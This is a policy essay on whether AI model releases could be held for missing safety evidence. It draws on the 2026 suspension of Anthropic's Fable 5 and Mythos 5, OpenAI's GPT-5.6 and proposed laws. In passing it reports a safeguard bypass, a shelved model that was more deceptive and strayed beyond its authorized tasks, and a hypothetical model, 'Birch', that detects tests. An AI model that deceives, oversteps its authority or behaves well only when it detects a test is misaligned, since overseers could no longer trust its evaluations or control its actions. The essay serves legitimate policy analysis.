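On September 29, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). An auditor might well discover that a company had skipped an important test, but because the accord is voluntary, the company would decide whether to delay the release.

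### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government had already shown that it could stop a release by other means. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations that use it to defend computer systems.

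Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

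The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials called Anthropic on June 12, and the two sides disagree about what happened next. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source familiar with the calls says the company dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic says that officials gave no details and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

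At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign national could access either model, including foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models worldwide.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it now needs a license to export something. The department had often used such letters to block sales of computer chips to China. The order took effect at once, without public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not have to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

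Pressure to lift the order built quickly. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic that weekend, and a legal technology company sued on June 23. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after shutting it off.

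### Whether the order rested on danger or missing evidence

Under FDA's categories, the order was based on a claim of danger. Lutnick warned of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain or use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method Amazon found could make a cyber weapon work. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". None of them argued that Anthropic had failed to supply a test result.

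However, officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the reported method was. According to Fox Business, officials believed it gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic reviewed the report and found that it exposed only minor flaws. Every other model the company tried, including some much weaker ones, could match the single demonstrated attack.

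If the government could not tell which account was right, missing evidence would have been a more accurate reason for the order than danger. As when the dogs developed abnormal heart rhythms, a warning sign had raised the estimated risk without showing how large it was. The government could have asked how much of the model's restricted ability the method unlocked, and Anthropic could have run tests to answer.

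Law professor Rozenshtein (2026) makes a similar point on legal grounds in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The paper argues that to justify cutting off all foreign users, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was what the two sides disputed.

The reported method also cannot explain the whole order. It was a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the order covered Mythos 5 as well, which never had most of those safeguards and went only to selected organizations. The fear that foreign militaries might obtain the models applies to both, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

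The FDA has to give its reasons in a hold letter, but Anthropic says the letter it received gave no specific details of the security concern. In a letter posted by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked the department for the facts behind the order, the technical evaluations it had used, and the criteria for lifting it. They also asked whether other models with the same capability remained on the market. A drug company could expect the FDA to provide most of this information.

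### What the government tested before lifting the order

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the model would reach the wrong users, and that appropriate safeguards were in place (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He could limit that risk by naming who had access, much as FDA can let some patients continue treatment under a partial hold. But he did not explain in the letter what evidence had satisfied him, and he reserved the right to change the list at any time.

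Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it trained a new classifier for Fable 5, an automated filter that detects and blocks risky requests. The classifier stops the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

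That account comes from the company that needed a favorable result. If it is accurate, it raises a doubt about the order, because CAISI found the old safeguards strong too. A test of those safeguards against Amazon's method would have been most useful before June 12. The 99% figure applies only to the one method the new filter was built to stop, so it is little evidence of how the filter would handle methods nobody has reported.

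The remedy therefore included both a change to the product and new evidence about it, as when a drug sponsor lowers the dose and submits another study. Anthropic had no rule establishing in advance that this would be enough.

### How far the export power reaches

The legal basis for the order is uncertain. Export rules cover handing over a technology, such as the files that make up a model. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but not the model. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it a stretch to treat this as an export and notes that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting many of its answers.

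Even if the order was lawful, export control is a poor tool for dealing with missing evidence. The provisions Lutnick cited concern military intelligence uses and technologies essential to national security, not whether a developer has done enough testing. They would fit badly if, for example, a company had never checked whether its safeguards stop an American user from getting help with a biological weapon.

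The order still puts pressure on companies to accept voluntary reviews, because a company that refuses one risks a much harsher order on another ground. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the executive order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this threat makes the framework voluntary in name only. The center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of the administration, but Kessler's statement supports its argument.

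### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners while the administration worked out how to test new models. This was a request, not an order, but it is the closest the US government has come to delaying a model for missing evidence. It was also the first time the government had asked a US company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

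OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Instead, it gave access to around 20 companies. It said the government supported a wider release as long as no concerns emerged during further testing (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, 13 days later than planned.

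This was in effect a partial hold. A few users could use the model while officials collected more evidence, and the limits ended when testing finished. Officials cited security concerns but, unlike with Fable 5, did not publicly claim to have found a particular danger in GPT-5.6.

It lacked the other features that make a hold fair to the applicant, because OpenAI had no published standard to meet and no formal way to appeal. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The administration denied that it had held anything up. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had received a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. If that is true, OpenAI could have refused, though refusing two weeks after the Fable order would have been a considerable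 risk.

### The European Union's powers

The EU AI Act comes closer to the wording of FDA's rule. Article 91 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand documents and other information from the developer of a general-purpose AI model. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model if that information is "insufficient" to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code.

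Under this law, insufficient information leads to a test of the model rather than a delay. The AI Office does not have to wait for the developer to supply the missing information, which helps if the developer is slow or evasive. But the office needs the staff and skill to run the test, and the model can stay on the market in the meantime. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before a release, so there is no equivalent of the 30-day wait before a drug study can begin.

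Article 93 gives the Commission stronger options. The Commission can request that a developer comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. To request measures against a risk, it needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, which means a finding of danger or at least a well-supported suspicion of it.

The Act does not attach the same condition to restricting or withdrawing a model, and requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could therefore argue that a restriction is necessary because a developer refuses to provide the evidence needed to assess a serious risk. The developer would answer that lawmakers cannot have meant to make a recall easier to order than a milder safeguard, and that EU law requires measures to be proportionate. The developer probably has the better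 argument if it has cooperated and the evidence is still incomplete, but the Commission's case is much stronger if the developer has blocked an evaluation.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that ignores one of these requests or refuses access to a model. The fine can be up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025, left Articles 91 to 93 unchanged as proposed. It mainly concerned other matters, such as postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems.

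*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense and security think tank RUSI, contrasts the EU's published legal basis with the secret threshold in the US order. A developer can read the EU's powers in advance and prepare for them, but still cannot tell exactly how much evidence will be enough. For instance, the EU's code of practice for these models calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but does not define the term.

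### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish their approach to assessing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of those assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer does not follow its own published approach.

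A developer that promised to run a test and skipped it could therefore have to pay a penalty, but California could not delay the release until the test was done. A developer that promised little and honestly reported doing little might not be breaking the law. The reports could still help customers, journalists and other regulators see where evidence is missing.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The legislature's version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban resembled FDA's unreasonable-risk ground, but it would not have barred a release because evidence about the risk was missing. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

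### What companies require of themselves

Companies have gone further than governments in treating missing evidence as a reason to act. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards, including filters for dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model. It did so because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could give significant help to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. It had not established that Opus 4 could do this. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5 a few months later.

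Both companies responded to uncertainty by adding protection instead of waiting for better evidence. EPA does much the same when it limits exposure to a new chemical that nobody has fully tested. This avoids a long delay, but it works only if the company has good evidence that the safeguards are effective.

Under its newer rules, OpenAI could hold a release for missing evidence. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published by the company in November 2026, describes its use of safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. If the argument depends on a test that nobody has run, the reviewers have a reason to refuse even if they have seen no sign of danger. Like the FDA's insufficient-information ground, this puts the burden of proof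 on those who want to go ahead.

OpenAI's best-known decision to hold back a model was closer to a finding of danger than to a hold for missing evidence. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do. The case does show that OpenAI will give up a planned release because of test results, and the company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

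A company's own rules bind it only as long as it chooses to keep them. The reviewers work for the company that wants to sell the model, and the company can rewrite the rules when they become inconvenient. An outside body that finds a gap in the evidence can only try to persuade the company to wait. UK AISI, for example, had no power to make Anthropic wait when the company released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it.

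## Whether an AI release could be held for incomplete test evidence

The argument for a law that lets officials impose a release hold over missing test evidence has five premises:

1. Some frontier models carry serious risks to the public.
2. The developer controls the evidence about its model.
3. Officials can specify the evidence they need.
4. The developer can supply it.
5. Waiting for the evidence does less harm than releasing the model without it.

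The first two are true of most frontier models. The third and fourth are true of only some kinds of evidence, which limits how broad such a power should be.

### Which models and whose evidence

In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) limits developers' obligations to four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The evidence so far is mixed. Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test, but AI models did not significantly help novices in the laboratory trial. The argument does not depend on every frontier model being dangerous, because the missing test is meant to identify the ones that are.

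Most AI products could not cause a catastrophe, so a rule needs a threshold for which systems it covers. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would cover any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anthropic suggests 10²⁵, but only for companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Computing power is a rough guide to danger. Anthropic expects that developers may eventually need less of it to train a dangerous model, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.

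The developer has the model, the internal test results and the staff who understand both, but it lacks the government's classified knowledge of weapons, which it may need to judge whether a model's advice would work. Using this knowledge to test models would require clearances and data-sharing arrangements that do not yet exist in usable form, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critical reading of a plan that OpenAI published in June. If only the government can run a test, the government's failure to run it should not count against the developer.

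### Proving safety or filling a gap

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) want AI developers to carry a heavier burden than drug sponsors do. In *Affirmative safety*, they argue that developers should have to show that they keep risks below limits set by a regulator. One of their illustrative limits is a 1 in 100,000 chance that AI-enabled biological weapons lead to a major global security risk. They note that US nuclear reactor designers already have to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

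Their best argument is that not understanding a system is itself a source of risk. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote after the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster that the success of earlier flights with the same fault did not guarantee the safety of the next one. Similarly, a model's good record is weak evidence of safety if nobody knows why the model behaved well.

But a reactor's designers can calculate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of its parts, and AI developers have no comparable method. *Taking control* (2023) would prohibit AI development above a certain amount of computing power without affirmative evidence of safety, but says that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". Wasil and colleagues suggest asking developers to tell deceptive models from honest ones by examining only the models' internal workings, but they acknowledge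 that research on those workings had not yet produced results that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. The research has advanced since then, but a law that required this kind of proof now would come close to a ban on new frontier models.

A hold for a missing test could be much narrower. Officials would have to identify a question about a serious risk that the developer had left unanswered and that a known test could answer. They would not have to be satisfied that a model's total risk was below some limit.

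Daniel Carpenter, a historian of FDA, and Carson Ezell concluded in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that FDA-style approval would suit frontier AI poorly if lawmakers simply copied it. A model is harder to define as a product than a drug is, its possible harms are deeply uncertain and can spread beyond its users, and several companies may share responsibility for it. They thought better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could help with some of these problems. *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites their work, is more favorable to approval but recommends several preparatory steps.

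These objections are somewhat weaker against a hold than against approval, because an agency can let a release go ahead without certifying that the model is safe. Defining the product is still difficult, because a hold has to specify a version of the model and its safeguards, and the agency has to decide which later changes require new tests.

Khan argues that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, AI's ability to improve itself, or even cyber and weapons capabilities. For cyber and biology, the problem is mostly a lack of agreement, since evaluators already have tests and a regulator could choose among them, much as the EU set standard data requirements for chemicals. A regulator could also choose a test for loss of control, but it would not know whether a model had passed only because it recognized that it was being tested.

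### What developers and lawmakers have proposed

Anthropic's framework gets around some of this by specifying who must evaluate a model and under what conditions, instead of listing particular tests. A government agency could act on any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or independent evaluations.
- The evaluator was not qualified or independent enough.
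- The evaluator had too little time or access for a "high-integrity evaluation".
- The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

Three of the four concern missing or inadequate evidence, which makes this the AI proposal closest to FDA's insufficient-information ground. The agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. It could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the violation, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

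The proposal has two weaknesses as a release hold. A developer would publish its report on a model at release, so the agency might find the gap too late to stop that release and be able to stop only the next one. The term "high-integrity" also requires as much judgment as FDA's "sufficient".

Two days after Anthropic published the framework, the government suspended two of the company's models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that recalling a model over one narrow way around its safeguards would essentially halt all new releases if officials applied that standard to every developer. A demand for missing evidence could have the same effect if officials asked developers to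 prove that no such method exists.

By October Anthropic was circulating a draft bill with a much higher bar. A judge could halt a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). If that report is complete, missing evidence would no longer be enough to stop a release. The change may reflect what Anthropic thinks Congress would pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state AI bills had made little progress, while modest ones close to industry practice had become law.

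The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would likewise let the commerce secretary use the bill's strongest power, suspending a model, only if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk with the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors.

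The bill deals with missing evidence through disclosure and fines. Independent evaluators would have to report any material limit on their access to a very large developer's information. A developer that refused access could be fined up to $1 million a day, and a court could order it to comply. But the developer would not have to delay a release until the evaluators finished.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill goes further in one respect. It would bar a developer from releasing a model unless the developer took part in a federal testing program and handed over whatever materials the program needed, potentially including the model itself. The minimum fine would be $1 million a day. But the bill does not require a model to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperated could release one that had failed them all. It also sets no deadline for the testing and does not make clear whether a developer has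 to wait for the results.

OpenAI's June plan would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan observes that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time.

### What a delay would cost

Unlike participants in a drug trial, people who might catch a virus made with a model's help have not agreed to any risk, so the case for requiring evidence first seems stronger for AI. But an unnecessary hold is also harder to justify. A drug hold mainly affects a small group of people whom it also protects, whereas a release hold would keep a model from millions of users who have not agreed to wait, including some who need it to find security flaws or do medical research.

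Opponents of government clearance have good reason to worry that officials could abuse a power to hold releases for missing evidence. Officials can nearly always ask for more evidence, so this power is easier to use against a company the government dislikes than a power that requires a finding of danger. Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, three months before the suspension, after the company sought limits on how its models would be used. Rasser's argument does not depend on the suspension having been retaliation.

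Another objection is that large companies could use the rules to their advantage. They can afford the required tests and may help write them. A start-up has to pay for the same tests before it can sell its first frontier model. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier.

Rasser answers that the present system is already open to capture, because without a trusted process, the government can base its actions on companies' unverified claims, such as Amazon's report in June. This is a good argument for some process, but it does not show that a new agency would resist political pressure. The best protection is to give the agency little discretion.

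In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defense. If they are right, a release hold protects people only until someone can get similar help from another model. Faster vaccine production and better-protected software would help protect people no matter which model an attacker used.

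This reduces but does not eliminate the value of a hold. The most capable model may have no equal for several months, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. Anthropic's framework recommends investing in resilience as well as testing, and warns that the most important investments take years. Kapoor and colleagues also ask how drug testing could become faster. The same question matters for AI because a hold is much less burdensome if the missing test takes a week instead of two months.

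Suppose a model's release is worth $500 million a month to its users and developer, and running a missing test would delay the release by a month but might prevent a catastrophe costing $100 billion. The delay is worthwhile if the test lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.5 percentage points, since $500 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.5%.

If half the people who would misuse the model could do the same harm with a rival's, delaying this model would prevent only half as much harm, so the risk would have to be twice as high to justify the delay. But if a limited release preserved 60% of the model's value, the month's delay would cost $200 million and the threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.2 percentage points.

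Nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe that precisely. Officials have much more control over the losses a hold causes, which they can reduce by choosing short tests and allowing limited use while the tests run.

### The elements of a workable rule

A rule based on these arguments would need at least six elements:

- A published list of required evidence. For each item, the list should name the harm in question, an accepted test and the results that would change the decision. The agency should have to consult the public before adding to the list.
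- A written deficiency notice. The agency should identify the missing item, explain why it cannot assess the risk without it and state what would end the hold. The FRONTIER Act would require similar details in its emergency orders, including the criteria for lifting them.
- A deadline. The agency could have 30 days to review a complete file and 14 days to review the developer's response to a notice. If it missed either deadline, the release could go ahead.
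- A limit on new demands. After the first notice, the agency could ask for more only if new results or events raised a question it could not reasonably have asked before.
- A restricted release in the meantime. The developer could offer the model to selected users, or without the capability in question, if it had evidence that the restriction worked.
- An appeal. The developer should get a quick hearing before someone who did not impose the hold, followed by a court if necessary.

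The deadline is the most debatable element. Letting releases go ahead by default protects developers from a slow agency, but if the agency lacked staff, models would be released without being examined. Under the alternative, the chemical rule, EPA's staff shortages keep new products off the market. For AI, the FDA default seems better, as long as the agency has a separate emergency power to stop a model it has reason to think is dangerous. Congress would also have to fund the agency well enough to meet its deadlines.

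Having one group write the list and another apply it would help prevent abuse. The Federation of American Scientists recommends using federally funded research centers as outside assessors under the June executive order. These centers already work for the government, have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. An outside assessor would add time, so the time it takes should count toward the agency's deadline.

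A restricted release is compatible with *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues that requiring developers to demonstrate safety could encourage phased releases. A restricted release works only for models that a developer runs on its own computers. An open model would need the missing test before release, so the same rule would burden its developer more.

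Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional hold would expire automatically after 45 days, and a final hold after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it. Automatic expiry would be a mistake when the developer could run the missing test, because the developer could wait for the hold to expire instead. It makes more sense when the developer has run every test the agency named and the risk is still unclear.

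### Three invented models

Suppose three companies submit models called Alder, Birch and Cedar under this rule.

Alder's developer has tested the model's cyber capabilities and safeguards but not whether it helps novices with dangerous biology. The published list requires a six-week test of this. The agency sends a deficiency notice on day 20. The developer finishes the test on day 62, and the agency replies by day 76. The hold delays the full release by 46 days, from day 30 to day 76. In the meantime, selected companies can use Alder for programming with its biology answers blocked, if the developer has shown that the block works.

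This hold fits the insufficient-information ground. The developer knows what is missing and how to supply it, and it could have avoided the delay by running the test before applying. If the test shows that Alder gives novices little help, the agency has to lift the hold.

Birch's developer has run every required test. Birch behaved well in all of them, but it identified nearly every run as a probable test. The agency cannot tell how Birch will behave in ordinary use, so the information is insufficient in the FDA's terms. But the agency cannot name a test that would settle the question. It could ask for more realistic scenarios, but Birch might detect those too. Birch could still be on hold a year later, and by then its developer would probably have replaced it with a model even better at detecting tests.

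Under a fair rule, the agency could request one more set of experiments, limited to perhaps 60 days. If the results were still unclear, it would have to either allow the release, possibly with conditions such as close monitoring and no unsupervised access to important systems, or justify refusing it.

Supporters of affirmative safety could object that this favors the models people understand least, since a model that is good enough at spotting tests would be released after 60 days. This is a fair objection and a reason to keep conditions on Birch after release. But an indefinite hold would effectively ban models like Birch, and Congress should decide on a ban deliberately. Holding models because they mention tests would also give developers a reason to train them not to, which would hide the problem from evaluators without solving it.

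Cedar's developer has run every test. With Cedar's help, 40% of novices completed the dangerous biology tasks, compared with 5% without it, and testers got past its safeguards within a day. These results are clear, so asking for another test would be a pretext. To stop the release, the agency needs the power to act on a finding of danger. The developer would then have to fix Cedar's safeguards and show that they work, or dispute the finding.

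A law that contained only the missing-evidence power would tempt officials to disguise findings of danger as requests for data. The existing proposals mostly have the opposite gap, as a comparison of when each would let the government block a release shows:

| Proposal | Alder (test missing) | Birch (results unclear) | Cedar (found dangerous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | Yes, but perhaps only the developer's next model | Probably not | Yes, if the developer or evaluator finds a significant risk |
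| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Only if the developer does not cooperate | Only if the developer does not cooperate | Only if the developer does not cooperate |
| OpenAI's June plan | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | No | No | Yes, if the risk is imminent |
| Anthropic's October draft, as reported | No | No | Yes, if the risk is imminent |

### What a US court would require

A court would first ask whether Congress had given the agency this power. The June executive order does not grant it, export law is poorly suited to the purpose, and a president cannot create a new power over private companies by order alone. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency could claim a power of vast economic and political significance. Control over the release of frontier models might well be such a power, so an agency that based its claim on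 an old or vague statute would probably lose.

Congress could avoid that problem by stating in the law that an AI release can be held when evidence needed to assess its risks is missing. It could not preserve an existing rule, as it did for FDA in 1997, because no AI agency has one.

The FRONTIER Act would not authorize a hold for missing evidence. It would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, so they could not use an export letter for that purpose again. That limit would not clearly forbid a hold for missing evidence, which rests on a different ground.

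If the statute were clear, a court would probably review an individual hold on an AI release much as Judge Bates reviewed the FDA's hold on Vanda, without requiring proof of danger, unless the court treated the hold as a restriction on speech.

The free-speech objection is that the government would be blocking a model's release because of what text it might produce. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission before someone can speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film-licensing case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof, that any restraint before a court ruling must be brief, and that the court must decide promptly.

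If that standard applied, a hold for missing evidence would be harder to defend than a hold for danger. The insufficient-information ground requires the applicant to produce evidence, while *Freedman* requires the government to justify the restraint. An agency that admitted it did not know whether a model was harmful would struggle to meet that burden.

It is uncertain whether the standard would apply. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any ideas it expressed. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

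The government's case would be strongest for a model that can carry out cyberattacks by itself, because doing so is more conduct than expression. It would be weaker for a model that only explains biology, where the possible harm comes from what people learn. Even under the more lenient test the court used in *Corley*, the government has to show that the harm it fears is real and not merely conjectural. Evidence that similar models have helped people cause harm would be valuable here, even if nobody had tested the model in question.

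Congress could reduce the legal risk by applying the same tests to every model above the threshold, whatever opinions the model expresses, and by requiring the agency to go to court quickly. Under one option in Anthropic's framework, the agency could obtain remedies only by suing the developer. The FRONTIER Act carries more legal risk because a developer generally could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaced it. The bill makes an exception for claims that the law itself is unconstitutional, but a developer that objected only to how the secretary had used the law might have to wait up to 45 days. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after about 10 weeks, so a 45-day wait could last more than half the time that a model is its developer's newest.

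The speech question is hardest for open models. A developer that publishes a model's files can argue that it is publishing information, much as the plaintiff in *Junger* wanted to publish code. A hold would block that publication entirely. The government would have to rely on the fact that nobody can recall the files afterwards. That is a strong reason to test first, but it does not by itself show that the model would cause harm.
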